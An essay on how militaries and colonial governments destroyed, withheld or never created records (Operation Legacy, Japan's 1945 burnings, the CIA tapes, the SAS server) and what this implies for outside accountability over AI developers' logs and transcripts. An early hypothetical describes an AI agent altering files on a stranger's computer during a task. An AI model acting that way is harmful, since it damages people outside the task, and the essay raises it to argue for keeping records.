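# Secrecy and lost records in military history and AI development

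## Records, secrecy and accountability

People outside an organisation rely mainly on its records to work out what it did. Armed forces and governments have destroyed, discarded and hidden records, and historians cannot fully reconstruct the events those records described. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now hold nearly all the evidence of how they trained their models and what those models did, and they decide how long to keep most of it. If they destroy or withhold that evidence, outsiders may be unable to hold them to account. Military and colonial history has many cases of such loss, although armies and software companies keep records for different reasons and under different laws.

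Before British Guiana became independent in 1966, British officials planned to destroy documents so that the incoming government would not learn how its former rulers had operated, according to an article from Carleton University. Officials in other colonies did the same under the policy known as Operation Legacy. In Africa and Asia, according to History Workshop, they burned government records on bonfires that lasted for days. Records of what an AI system did could also be lost, even if nobody meant to hide them. Suppose a company's AI system alters files on a stranger's computer while working on a task. The company logs every action the system takes but deletes the logs after a fixed number of weeks. If the stranger notices the damage some months later and asks what happened, the logs will be gone. The company may not have meant to conceal anything, but the stranger has much the same problem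 as a new government whose predecessors burned their files.

A large AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer starts with random weights and runs the model over enormous quantities of text, while software gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. In a further round of training, people or automated graders score the model's answers, and the software shifts the weights towards answers that score well. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The developer usually deploys the model on servers that receive customers' requests over the internet. The stored record of a request and its reply is an inference log. The model can also work as an agent, with a surrounding program that gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model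 writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. The record of such a run, with its instructions, written reasoning, tool use and results, is a transcript.

### Records, secrecy and the duty to explain

A record is information, on paper or in digital form, that someone makes or receives in the course of an activity and keeps as evidence of it. American federal law has a similar definition, but govinfo's *Definition of records* (section 3301 of title 44 of the US Code) also covers information that is "appropriate for preservation", even if an agency has not preserved it. An agency therefore cannot stop something from being a record by throwing it away quickly. The definition applies to information in any medium. *Federal Records Management*, the US National Archives' guide for agencies, counts software and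 code written by federal employees as records, but not the computers that run them.

Organisations normally follow a retention schedule, a rule that sets how long they keep each kind of record before destroying it or sending it to an archive. Secrecy is separate, since an organisation can keep a record for a century and show it to nobody. Governments keep information secret through classification, which legally restricts it to cleared people on grounds of national security. Companies use proprietary secrecy, withholding information to protect their trade secrets, security or position in a lawsuit. Disclosing classified information can be a crime, but a company can usually lift its own secrecy whenever it likes.

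Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. Scholars disagree about whether the threat of consequences belongs in the definition. Bovens included it because he thought that without it an actor merely hands over information and commits itself to nothing. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce a recommendation, but a parliament can press a minister to act on it.

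On this definition, transparency is not enough, because an organisation may publish a great deal without any particular body examining it or demanding an answer. The forum still needs information, and it must be available after the event, because people give account of things they have already done. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability starts with "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" and only then moves on to standards and sanctions. Missing records hinder the first step and therefore the later ones. Even a court with full powers to punish can be left with only the actor's own explanation.

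External accountability is the ability of people outside an organisation, including courts, regulators, victims and historians, to establish what it did and to demand an explanation or a remedy. This definition is slightly wider than Bovens's concept because it includes historians, who can seldom impose consequences on anyone. It is also narrower in that it excludes the managers and internal auditors to whom staff answer every day.

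### Five conditions for reconstructing an event

For an outsider to establish from records what happened, perhaps decades later, someone must first have made a record and then kept it. The outsider must then be able to find it, read it, and trust it.

Many records that researchers expect to find never existed. The management scholar David Kirsch helped build an archive of business plans from more than three thousand internet companies of the 1990s. He initially assumed that every founder seeking money submits much the same kind of document. Kirsch (2009) reported in *The Record of Business and the Future of Business History* that fewer than 40 per cent of the companies had submitted a formal plan, and that almost half of the plans did not state how much money the founders wanted.

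The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, auditor of the failed energy company Enron, destroyed records even though its officials knew that an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission was imminent. The officials directed employees to follow the firm's retention policy, which meant destroying documents that the commission would want, according to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*.

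A surviving record is of no use if nobody can find it. When American historians campaigned for access to company files in the twentieth century, they learned that some firms had warehouses so full of unsorted paper that the firms could not use it either. Other records can be found but not consulted. In his foreword to Cowling's *Legal Records at Risk* (2019), a study of private legal archives in England and Wales, William Twining described the view among lawyers that an archive of arbitration records is unthinkable. Confidentiality clauses bind the parties to an arbitration forever, and often even its existence is supposed to be secret.

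Trust is the hardest condition to check. According to Imperial & Global Forum's *Destroying and Doctoring the Empire's Past* (2025), the Colonial Office tacitly encouraged departing officials in Guiana, Malta and South Africa to remove particular papers from folders, and officials in North Borneo searched correspondence for content to remove. A successor government then received a folder that looked complete. In one respect this is worse than losing the whole folder, because people are more likely to notice a missing folder and ask about it. The usual protection is an independent custodian, someone outside the organisation's control who holds a copy or a separate record of the same events.

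### Destruction, closure and non-creation

An outsider can be left without a record for three reasons. The record may have been destroyed, it may survive but be unavailable to outsiders because of classification, proprietary secrecy or a locked store, or nobody may have written anything down. The person who asks for the file usually cannot tell which of these has happened, because no document arrives in any of the three cases. The holder may know the reason but decline to give it, or may no longer know.

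One surviving document from British Guiana allowed officials to destroy certain records on the ground that copies existed in England. Yet Carleton University points out that the British government has released no such copies among the colonial files it later opened. Someone may have destroyed the copies too, they may be in a closed store, or the official who wrote the instruction may have been wrong about them. Historians outside the government cannot tell which explanation is correct.

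Whether a record was closed, destroyed or never created affects what anyone can still do to recover it. A minister can declassify a closed file, a judge can order a company to produce one, and sometimes the passage of time is enough. Diptée (2024), in *Operation Legacy*, notes that the world learned only in 2011 of a British policy that dated from the 1950s. Papers that officials had shipped to Britain could still come to light after half a century, unlike those they had burned. A destroyed record can be recovered only by luck, if a duplicate survives or the contents can be pieced together from other sources. If no record was created, an investigator has to rely on witnesses and indirect traces. A participant can write an account later, but that account is evidence of what the participant remembered.

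Closure is also the least stable of the three, because the holder of a closed record can still destroy it. An outsider who accepts a delay relies on the holder, or on a law that restrains the holder, to keep the record intact until the delay ends.

It is also easier to assign blame for destroying a record than for never creating one. Destroying a record requires someone to act, or at least to start a disposal schedule, and a court can ask who did it and when. Failing to create a record seldom involves an identifiable act, so it is hard to forbid except by telling officials in advance what they must write down.

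### What public-records law requires of governments

The Federal Records Act, the common name for several chapters of title 44 of the US Code, requires the head of each federal agency to "make and preserve" records that adequately document its organisation, policies, decisions and essential transactions. The text is in the US National Archives' *Records Management by Federal Agencies (44 U.S.C. Chapter 31)*. One stated purpose is to protect the legal and financial rights of people whom the agency's activities directly affect. Agencies must submit their disposal schedules for approval to the Archivist of the United States, the head of the National Archives, who determines whether a record is permanent or may eventually be destroyed. The Archivist also makes the final decision on whether something is a record.

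An agency head who learns that records have been unlawfully destroyed, or are at risk of it, must notify the Archivist, and must act through the Attorney General to recover unlawfully removed records. If the agency head fails to act, or seems to be taking part, the Archivist must ask the Attorney General to step in and must inform Congress. But the Archivist and the Attorney General both belong to the executive branch, so the arrangement is weakest when officials across the branch want the records gone.

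In 2026, a dispute over the Presidential Records Act, a separate statute covering presidential papers, tested this weakness. The Department of Justice issued a memorandum declaring the Act unconstitutional, and the American Historical Association's *AHA Files Lawsuit to Defend the Presidential Records Act* announced a court challenge. Johnson's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) summarised the administration's position as being that papers created in the White House belong to Donald Trump. On 20 May a federal judge ordered officials to follow the Act for the time being and to preserve their text messages, including those on Signal, according to *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) by CREW, a watchdog group and one of the plaintiffs. In October, appeal judges closely questioned the government's lawyer about the limits of a president's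 authority over his own work documents, as Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reported. Even a long-standing statute may therefore protect records only as long as courts are willing to enforce it.

Britain's law mostly covers what happens to a file after it is written. Under section 3 of the *Public Records Act 1958*, whoever is responsible for public records must select those worth keeping permanently, under the guidance of the Keeper of Public Records, and transfer them to the archive within 20 years of their creation. Parliament shortened this limit from 30 years, with a transition that began in 2013. The Act instructs departments to destroy the records they do not select or dispose of them in some other way, and departments destroy most of them. Lawful destruction is thus an ordinary part of record-keeping in both countries, and the safeguard is that someone outside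 the department has a say in what is destroyed.

The British Act has two gaps that affect later reconstruction. First, it does not require departments to keep records of their work, according to guidance from The National Archives in London; the Civil Service Code is what requires civil servants to keep accurate official records. Second, a department may hold files back beyond 20 years if it needs them for administrative purposes or if they ought to stay there "for any other special reason". A minister must approve, and an advisory council reviews the applications, but the phrase is broad enough to allow very long closure. Transferred files are not automatically open to readers, because the Freedom of Information Act 2000 governs access. The public had no general statutory right to see old government records until the 1958 Act came into force in 1959, and that right applied only after 50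 years, according to The National Archives' *History of the Public Records Acts*.

### Private companies

No general law of this kind covers private companies in either country. The New York State Archives' *Retention and Disposition of Non-Government Records* says that the state's official retention schedules do not apply to commercial ventures, though particular statutes or contracts may. *Statutory Recordkeeping Obligations*, a chapter for American lawyers, lists employment, pensions and workplace-safety laws among such statutes, and the safety rules can require a company to keep documents for 30 or 40 years. In Britain, The National Archives' *Provision of archives* names pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and railways among the industries with their own rules. These rules each protect a particular interest, such as a worker's health, and none requires a company to document its important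 decisions or give its old files to an archive.

American law also requires a company to preserve evidence once a lawsuit is under way, threatened or reasonably foreseeable. *The Duty to Preserve Evidence* explains that there is no general obligation before then, though a statute, contract or special circumstance can create one. Without such a duty, a company may delete records on its own schedule. Courts can penalise the loss or destruction of evidence after the duty begins, which lawyers call spoliation. The Supreme Court read the criminal law narrowly in 2005, when it unanimously overturned Arthur Andersen's conviction for witness tampering. According to Mondaq's summary of the ruling, the statute did not cover a defendant who was unaware of doing wrong or had no particular official proceeding in mind. The justices also accepted that retention policies are common in business and that a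 manager may ordinarily tell employees to follow a valid one.

Kirsch argued that companies have good reason to use this freedom. Any single old record has only a tiny chance of exposing a firm to a ruinous lawsuit, but the firm and its shareholders would bear the whole cost, while historians and the public benefit from preserved records without paying anything. So firms adopt "document retention policies" that in practice schedule records for destruction, and they apply them so broadly that nobody can accuse the firm of picking out one awkward file. In Kirsch's view, paper had survived largely because no one bothered to clear the file rooms, whereas software can track every digital copy and erase it on the due date. He guessed that the change would cut a business record's chance of reaching an archive by several orders of magnitude. He had no measurements to support the figure, and cheap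 storage may well have helped records survive since then.

His argument also depends on records losing their value to a company as they age. A developer that trains new models on old logs has a reason to keep them that the startups in Kirsch's archive did not have. But it will keep what is useful for training, and an investigator may need other records, such as one showing which employee approved an agent's access to a particular system.

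## Military and colonial records destroyed by order

When an organisation destroys records on purpose, officials tell subordinates which files to destroy. The subordinates sort the files, burn or erase some of them, and often record that they have done so. These instructions and receipts sometimes survive, and historians have used them to trace each stage of Britain's Operation Legacy. Japan's army in 1945, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 2005 and a contractor for UK Special Forces in 2016 also destroyed material relevant to alleged crimes. The stated reasons ranged from military secrecy to speeding up a computer migration.

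### Operation Legacy

On 3 May 1961 the Colonial Office in London sent the government of Tanganyika a telegram, copied to Kenya, about disposing of classified records. The National Archives' *Foreign and Commonwealth Office and predecessors*, the catalogue entry for the surviving files, says the general rule was that a newly independent government should not receive papers that might embarrass the British government or any other. The rule also covered papers that might embarrass police officers, soldiers, public servants "or others eg police informers", compromise intelligence sources, or be used "unethically" by the new ministers. The Colonial Office also saw little point in handing over documents of no value to the new government.

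Only part of this rule concerned security. It protected both an informer whom former rebels might kill and a policeman who had tortured prisoners, since exposure would "embarrass" either of them. According to Still We Rise's *Operation Legacy* (2021), a compilation of British press reports, officials in Northern Rhodesia were also ordered to destroy papers that a reader might take, "either reasonably or by malice", as a sign of racial prejudice or religious bias by the British government. This wording required them to destroy a document even when it was good evidence of prejudice.

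In many colonies officials separated "legacy" files, which the new government would inherit, from "watch" files, which they stamped with a red W and either destroyed or sent to Britain. Cobain, Bowcott and Norton-Taylor (2012) reported in *Britain destroyed records of colonial crimes* that Special Branch, the political police, oversaw the vetting in Kenya, and that only government employees who were British subjects "of European descent" could take part. In many colonies a committee of two senior administrators and a Special Branch officer made the decisions. The vetting rule protected the police, among others, from embarrassment, so some of the sorters may have had a personal interest in the result.

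The racial restriction also left some colonies with too few staff to destroy their files. In British Guiana, two secretaries burned files in an oil drum in the grounds of Government House until the army agreed to help. In Belize, a visiting officer from MI5, the domestic security service, decided that all the sensitive files should be burned, and the Royal Navy helped him burn them with several gallons of petrol.

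British governors and their British aides kept some of the most sensitive letters out of the ordinary files, in a parallel series headed "Personal" that local ministers could not see. Diptée found that British Guiana joined this system in 1953, less than a month after Cheddi Jagan won the colony's first democratic election and thirteen years before independence.

Officials in Kenya had instructions to burn documents to ash and break up the ashes, or to sink them in weighted crates in deep water without currents, as far from the coast as practicable. In Malaya in 1957, officials sent five lorry-loads of papers to the navy's incinerator in Singapore. According to *The shadow continuum* (Karabinos, 2015), which draws on work by the historian Mandy Banton, they did this because Malayans worked at the largest incinerator in Kuala Lumpur and at the port, and would have noticed. British officials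 also remembered that smoke from burning files had hung over Delhi in 1947, to the delight of the local press.

Colonial officials also tried to hide the gaps in the records. Legacy files were not to mention watch files, and an official who removed a single file from a group was to replace it with a dummy, or "twin file". In 1963 an official in Malta suggested that the new government could have some papers "if they were doctored first". *Dirty Documents and Illegible Signatures* (Joel Hebert, 2024) cautions that the evidence of such doctoring is limited. Officials also admitted giving local politicians false information, according to the summary of Banton's 2012 research in the International Council on Archives' bibliography on displaced archives.

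London wanted proof that officials had destroyed the documents, so colonial governments sent back "destruction certificates", which left evidence of the burning. The certificates came from a system meant to stop leaks. The Colonial Secretary had centralised the handling of secret "accountable documents" in 1950, and Edward Hampshire's *'Apply the Flame More Searingly'* (2013) linked that system to the destruction before independence.

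Hampshire also worked from lists of files. None of the top-secret files on one Malayan list has survived. Handwritten drafts from North Borneo give the numbers and titles of defence files, including some that officials later destroyed. A historian can therefore know that a file existed, and roughly what it concerned, without being able to read it. For many colonies even the lists are missing. History Workshop's *Britain's Secret Archive of Decolonisation* complained in 2012 that the government had released no detailed inventories of the destroyed files, and said the dates of destruction would be especially valuable.

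A court case by Kenyan torture survivors brought to light the files that officials had shipped to Britain, which now fill 19,957 catalogue entries. Hebert put the number shipped at about 25,000 and the number burned or dumped at sea in the millions. The second figure can only be a rough estimate because nobody has a complete count of what the colonies held beforehand. Banton (2023), in *A ‘legacy of suspicion’*, noted that, at least in Britain, far less is known about the destroyed records than about the removed ones.

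British Guiana is the starkest gap, because the shipped collection contained none of its sensitive files. History Workshop argued that Britain would never have burned files with so much intelligence value during the Cold War, and suspected a second hidden archive. Hampshire's notes suggest a more mundane explanation for at least some of them. Just before independence, officials moved some documents to the strongroom of the British High Commission in Georgetown. In February 1967 a diplomat there wrote to London that there seemed "little justification for keeping" these "very old" papers, and the Commonwealth Office's security department approved their destruction. The papers were already in British hands by then, so no incoming government could have read them. The exchange does not account for every missing file or show what the papers contained.

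Cobain and colleagues found that officials involved in the purge faced prosecution if they took papers home, and some were prosecuted. They reported no penalty for anyone who burned files. The records that appear to be lost include reports that may have described the alleged massacre of 24 unarmed villagers by the Scots Guards in Malaya in 1948, and most of the sensitive documents from Aden, where the army's Intelligence Corps ran a secret torture centre in the 1960s. Other evidence can establish that the centre existed, but without the colony's own files it is much harder to learn which administrators knew about it and what they wrote to one another.

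### How far London directed the destruction

The files don't fully support the impression, given by the 1961 telegram, that London drew up Operation Legacy and the colonies carried it out. Malaya's lorries had made their journey four years before the telegram. Uganda's chief secretary used the operation's name in a circular of 28 February 1961, two months before the telegram, and Uganda's governor wrote to the Colonial Secretary in March. Both papers are in the same surviving file as the telegram.

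In a 2017 article on Operation Legacy, Shohei Sato argued that colonial governments developed significant parts of the policy themselves, in response to local conditions, rather than receiving a finished plan from the Colonial Office. In his account, they often had too little time and staff to think carefully about the records they were sorting. Hebert later reached a broadly similar conclusion, finding that officials learned from colleagues in other colonies but had to adapt what they learned because Britain governed its territories so differently.

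The temperament of individual officials also affected how many records were destroyed. In 1963, shortly before North Borneo and Sarawak joined Malaysia, one official in each colony took charge of the files. Terence O'Brien in North Borneo recommended burning most of what he reviewed, writing, "What's burnt won't be missed!" He had done similar work in Ceylon in 1948, when the British sorted whole groups of records without checking each file. Members of the new government found files about themselves among those left behind. Michael MacMullen in Sarawak wanted to hand over a slight majority of his files, and more of Sarawak's papers also survive in Britain. According to Karabinos, both men gave some thought to the records' historical value but reached different conclusions.

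Linebaugh's *Breaking Open the Colonial Cupboard* gives London a larger role. Officials in Kenya selected files using their own judgement and instructions from their administration, the Colonial Office or both. But security experts in London regarded Kenya's system of watch files as a model for other colonies, and several departments there kept the removed files secret for decades. Kenya also received inconsistent advice about destruction. Officials were told in one instruction to emphasise destroying files, but in another they were warned against repeating Malaya's "wholesale destruction" and advised to send home too much rather than too little.

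These accounts mostly differ in emphasis. London set the criteria, wanted certificates and approved some of the later burning, but it seldom chose individual files. Responsibility is therefore hard to assign even where the paperwork survives, because a minister could say that local officers had chosen the files, and the officers could say that they had applied the minister's rule. Further evidence may change the chronology. In *What did Britain have to cover up*, a later research project, Sato found clues to an early stage of the concealment among records left in Palestine, which Britain gave up in 1948.

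### Japan's military files in August 1945

Sato has also begun comparing Britain's destruction of records with imperial Japan's, which officials had days rather than months to carry out. Japan accepted the Allies' terms in mid-August 1945, and the first American advance parties landed on 28 August. The International Military Tribunal for the Far East, which tried Japan's wartime leaders in Tokyo, described the destruction in its 1948 judgment. On 14 August, the war minister ordered all army headquarters to burn confidential documents immediately. The same day, the commander of the military police sent his units instructions on how to burn large quantities efficiently.

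On 20 August the officer in charge of prisoner-of-war camps telegraphed commands across Asia. He told staff to treat any document that would be unfavourable in enemy hands as secret and to destroy it after use. In the same message he allowed personnel who had mistreated prisoners to transfer immediately or flee without trace. This permission suggests that the army was not burning documents only to protect military secrets, as it officially claimed.

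In his introduction to the US National Archives' *Researching Japanese War Crimes Records* (2006), Edward Drea cited an estimate by the director of Japan's military history archives that as much as 70 per cent of the army's wartime records had been lost. The prosecutors in Tokyo had to rely on other evidence, including affidavits by former prisoners, interrogations of the accused and the diary of Kido Koichi, a close adviser to the emperor. The tribunal's charter allowed this by freeing the judges from technical rules of evidence. The judges convicted all 25 defendants who remained at the end of the trial and treated the burning orders as proof of an organised effort to hide the mistreatment of prisoners. The indictment contained no separate charge for burning documents.

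The destruction did not protect the most senior men, but it made the trial easier to criticize. Defence lawyers could not cross-examine absent witnesses about their affidavits, which is partly why critics have doubted that the trial was fair. Other questions probably can't be answered now. For many killings of prisoners, nobody can show from army files which headquarters ordered them or knew of them. Historians' estimates of how many women the army forced into its brothels differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because no central count has survived.

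### The CIA interrogation tapes

In 2002 CIA officers at a secret prison in Thailand filmed their interrogations of two al-Qaeda suspects, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Some of the 92 videotapes showed waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, the head of the CIA's clandestine service, authorised officers to destroy all the tapes. He did not first tell the agency's director or its senior lawyer.

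In December 2007, when the *New York Times* was about to reveal the destruction, Michael Hayden, then the director, wrote to staff that the official reason was to protect the officers on the tapes, since al-Qaeda could identify them if the tapes leaked and take revenge on them or their families. That danger was real, but Rodriguez was also concerned about how the public would react. The day after the destruction, a colleague wrote in an internal email that Rodriguez thought the tapes would "make us look terrible" if the public saw them out of context, and that the trouble from destroying them would be small by comparison. The government released the email in 2010.

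A special prosecutor, John Durham, investigated for almost three years, and in November 2010 the Justice Department announced that it would charge nobody for destroying the tapes. Rodriguez, who had already retired, received a letter of reprimand. The American Civil Liberties Union had been suing for records of prisoners' treatment since before the tapes were destroyed, and it asked a federal judge to hold the CIA in contempt. In 2011 the judge declined but ordered the CIA to pay the group's legal costs. Because the tapes were gone, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee began reading the CIA's written cables about the two men. Their findings led to the committee's long study of the whole interrogation programme.

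Before the CIA destroyed the tapes, its Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, watched them and compared them with the written logs. In his 2004 report, he counted 83 applications of the waterboard to Abu Zubaydah. His staff also saw on the tapes that the interrogators used far more water than the Justice Department's legal approval described. Eleven tapes were blank, two were almost blank and two were broken, and the recordings missed 21 hours that included two waterboarding sessions. Nobody outside the agency can now repeat his comparison. Investigators still have the cables, but they cannot check whether the interrogators described their conduct accurately or whether the blank tapes had ever held anything.

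### The UK Special Forces server

In 2014 Britain's Royal Military Police opened Operation Northmoor, a £10 million investigation into allegations that special forces had executed detainees and civilians in Afghanistan. The investigators wanted to copy a server at Special Forces headquarters, part of a communications system codenamed Sonata. The BBC's *SAS war crimes inquiry obtains huge cache of new evidence* (2024) recounts the dispute from the logbook of the lead investigator, Major Jason Wright. He wanted to seize the server under police powers, but his senior officer directed him not to.

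Headquarters was about to move the server's contents to a new system, and it then offered, as a compromise, to let the police take the old machine afterward. The police agreed on condition that nobody altered or deleted anything in the meantime, and a staff officer at headquarters accepted this in writing. In 2016, during the move, a contractor ran the program SDelete on the server.

When a user deletes a file, a computer normally removes only its record of where the file is. The contents stay on the disk until new data overwrites them, and a forensic examiner can often recover them. SDelete overwrites the contents so that they cannot be recovered. The contractor said this would speed up the migration because the deleted data would not have to be moved. The exact terms of the agreement therefore matter. Declassified UK quoted Tessa Gregory, a lawyer for the Afghan families, who said the evidence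 showed that the police had asked for all data, "including already deleted data".

Wright wrote that the deletion was either an error or breakdown in communication at headquarters, or a deliberate attempt to keep the data from the police. He also recorded that headquarters staff had wiped a laptop in 2010, during an earlier investigation into another alleged killing, the day before the military police could collect it. He called the timing "coincidental at best". Arab News' *UK special forces chiefs allegedly deleted war crimes data ahead of probe* describes a submission in which the families' lawyers go further and allege a cover-up. The contractor's reason is still plausible, since administrators often clear old data before a migration. Any organisation that migrates data, including an AI developer, could give the same explanation, and an outsider would struggle to disprove it without records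 of who asked for the program and when.

Northmoor closed without a prosecution. The public inquiry that followed heard that the military police had been told to "take no action" over the deletion, according to Forces News' *Royal Military Police told to 'take no action' over special forces data*. The police had described the loss as irreversible. In December 2023, after several days of hearings about the server, someone offered the inquiry access to backups. With help from the Defence Serious Crime Command, the inquiry seized the data from undisclosed special forces locations, and by July 2025 it had recovered data from the drives, according to The Independent.

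Special forces had apparently held the backups throughout, but headquarters had never made them available to the military police. The evidence came to light about seven years after the deletion because an individual chose to come forward. The inquiry believes that the backups were made before the deletion, but outsiders do not yet know whether they contain everything that SDelete erased. *Independent inquiry into alleged unlawful activity by British armed forces* (2025) notes that the inquiry hears some evidence in closed sessions on national-security grounds, so outsiders may not learn everything that is on the drives. If the backups prove complete, the main loss will have been time. Northmoor's investigators never saw the data, and witnesses' memories have since faded.

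### When security justifies destroying files

Governments sometimes have good reason to burn papers. A captured list of informers can get people killed, and an enemy can use captured codes or plans in the next battle. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, a journalist from *The Times* found papers at the abandoned British embassy with the contact details of Afghan employees and job applicants. Embassy staff who burn such papers before they leave protect people who trusted them. Historians may lose evidence, but few would argue that the staff should leave the papers behind.

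The argument for destroying papers is strongest when there is no time to move them and nowhere safe to put them. British officials in most colonies were not in that position. Those in Aden had instructions to start burning papers a year before withdrawal. Papers could travel to Britain in the care of a British ship's master, and thousands did. North Borneo's chief secretary thought one set of reports unsuitable for local ministers, but sent them to Britain because they might help "some future Gibbon" write about the empire's decline. Officials burned the Malayan papers at a naval base, where they could presumably have put them on a ship instead.

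The burning could be defended as a way to avoid the expense of shipping everything and the risk that a clerk in London might leak an informer's name. Redaction addresses much of that risk. When Britain finally opened the shipped files, the historian overseeing the release promised that officials would black out only personal names. The danger to informers also cannot explain an order to destroy signs of racial prejudice. The loss of the files harmed the new governments as well as historians, since many were working papers that those governments needed. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first leader, described their removal as "a line drawn across our continuity".

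Britain handled the Hong Kong handover differently. Before returning the territory to China in 1997, officials copied about 27,000 files onto microfiche for London and left almost all the originals for the new administration. Matthew Hurst, who studied the transfer for Imperial & Global Forum, found no evidence of mass destruction or alteration. But officials had more than a decade to prepare and were dealing with a far more powerful successor. The copies in Britain remain closed to the public.

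The security argument holds for only some of the destruction in the other cases. A Japanese commander could reasonably burn codebooks during the fighting, but not the records of his prisoners after the surrender. The CIA had officers to protect, but it could have locked the tapes in a vault at its headquarters, where it already kept many similar secrets. In the case of the Special Forces server, the contractor's reason had nothing to do with security, and Britain's own military police wanted the data.

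Even when officials are justified in destroying records, they can keep an inventory of them elsewhere. The governor of British Guiana sent London a schedule, described as "formidable" in one surviving document, showing what had become of the secret documents in his care. Such an inventory can be sensitive, since a file's title may identify an informer, but officials can black out a name on a list as easily as in a file. With the schedule, historians could at least count the missing files and see when each was destroyed. In 2012 they were still asking the Foreign Office to release it.

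## Military records never written, routinely discarded or kept closed

Many military records are lost without anyone ordering them hidden. Soldiers may never write a report, or an office may throw out its copy because it believes another office has one. Other records survive in closed storage while historians write accounts without knowing they exist. Secrecy often contributes to these losses, usually by causing confusion or limiting the number of copies, and less often because someone wants to hide evidence.

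### Field records from Iraq and Afghanistan

American law requires army units to keep field records, such as daily journals, situation reports, plans and accounts of each action. *Lost to History*, a 2012 investigation by ProPublica and *The Seattle Times*, found that dozens of units in Iraq and Afghanistan had destroyed these records or failed to keep them. Army historians who searched bases from 2007 found no records on hand for at least 15 brigades that had served in Iraq between 2003 and 2008 and at least five that had served in Afghanistan. Another 72 units had some records, but too few for an adequate history. The reporters also asked four units for a month's records each. Three found nothing and the fourth did not reply.

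After the 1991 Gulf War, when veterans reported unexplained illnesses, the Army could not say where many units had been, and it spent years and millions of dollars working out who might have breathed toxic smoke. It then set up a central system for electronic records, but the agency in charge could not force units to send anything. In March 2003 the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, ordered the forces to keep all records of the Iraq war. By late October 2005 the agency had received no documents from Iraq or Afghanistan. The Army and Central Command, the headquarters with overall authority in Iraq, each thought the other was responsible for certain reports. A former Central Command records manager told ProPublica that something had to be dropped.

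Some units wrote reports and then erased them. Their computers held classified files, and officers were unsure whether they could take such files home. According to an Army presentation, in 2005 the corps that oversaw all Army units in Iraq told them to wipe or smash their hard drives before leaving. A brigade of the Washington National Guard received a similar order in 2009, a year after the Army issued new guidelines to protect records. The commanders apparently wanted to protect classified information. The reporters described no case of a unit wiping a drive to hide misconduct, but nobody can now check what was on the drives.

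Christopher DeLara, a personnel clerk who also served as a gunner on convoys in Baghdad, applied in 2006 for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress. His discharge papers gave no dates for his time overseas, and officials searched twice for records of the attacks he described and found none. He won his claim in 2011, after his former company commander confirmed in writing that DeLara had come under fire. The Department of Veterans Affairs said that missing field records were not a major cause of delay, since medical files and witnesses can be enough. In 2010 it began accepting a veteran's own account of combat stress if its medical examiner agreed. That change did not help Lorenzo Campbell, who had injured his knee during a rocket attack in 2004. He learned that the records of the attack were classified and still on computers in Iraq, and his claim took four years.

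In 2013 the Secretary of the Army, John McHugh, conceded to Congress that "gaps exist" in the Army's war records. Nearly all the records of the 82nd Airborne Division, which had deployed several times, were missing, according to ProPublica's *Army Says War Records Gap Is Real, Launches Recovery Effort*. McHugh ordered every command to send what it had to the Army's Center of Military History, which had already collected 92 terabytes of material from the wars. The family of Jacob Butler, a soldier killed in Iraq, was still waiting for a report on his death nine years later, according to ProPublica's *A Son Lost in Iraq, but Where Is the Casualty Report?*

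Field records can also settle disputes that arise long after a war. In 1999 journalists drew on them to document that American troops had killed civilians at No Gun Ri, South Korea, in 1950. Other reporters then used the same kind of records to show that one supposed witness had not been there. Historians will have no such check on accusations or denials about a brigade that kept no records.

### The Signal chat on strikes in Yemen

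Officials can also have records deleted automatically. Users of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, can set messages to disappear after a chosen time, and the company keeps no copies on its servers. In March 2025 senior American officials used a Signal group to discuss air strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. The national security adviser had added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of *The Atlantic*, by mistake. About two hours before the strikes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the types of aircraft and their launch and attack times.

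The DoD Inspector General (2025), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, asked for Hegseth's personal phone and for his messages from around that day. His office refused to hand over the phone and supplied screenshots taken on 27 March, after many of the messages had been automatically deleted. The department also had a fuller version that the White House had pieced together from participants' phones and press reports, but declined to share it, saying the department had not created it. The investigators therefore relied on the transcript that *The Atlantic* had published. They compared it with a classified email that the regional commander had sent the evening before, and found the same aircraft and times and one identical sentence. Hegseth later confirmed in writing that he had sent the message.

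Federal officials who do business on a private messaging account must copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. The DoD Inspector General concluded that Hegseth and his office had broken this rule. A department lawyer blamed Hegseth's busy work and travel schedule but provided no documents to support this. An official also told the investigators that Hegseth had posted the same attack details in a second chat, called "Defense Team Huddle". Hegseth declined to give any information about it, according to News From The States. The investigators had no published transcript of that chat to use instead.

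*American Oversight v. Hegseth* (2025) shows how little a court can do once records are lost. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued Hegseth and other cabinet members in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Under earlier rulings, private groups may challenge an agency's record-keeping policy, but they cannot sue because an individual official violated an adequate one. Judge James Boasberg found the written policies adequate and saw too little evidence that staff generally were following their chiefs' example. He could offer no remedy for messages already lost, partly because American Oversight had itself argued that nobody could recover them.

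For messages still at risk, the judge ordered officials to follow the reporting steps in the Federal Records Act, which go through the Archivist. The acting Archivist was Marco Rubio, who was also Secretary of State and a member of the original chat. The court dismissed the case on 1 May 2026 after the two sides agreed to end it, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Cabinet, Nonprofit End Suit Aiming to Recover Signal Chat* (2026) reported. The separate order on presidential records later that month went further in one respect, barring White House staff from sending presidential records by disappearing message unless they copied an official account, according to the American Historical Association.

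It is hard to infer why someone set a deletion timer. People use timers for ordinary security, since they leave fewer messages to read on a stolen phone, and AI companies apply similar timers to their customers' logs. A timer also deletes casual messages along with attack plans. But Hegseth had several secure government channels in the room where he was working, so security is a weak reason for using a private app.

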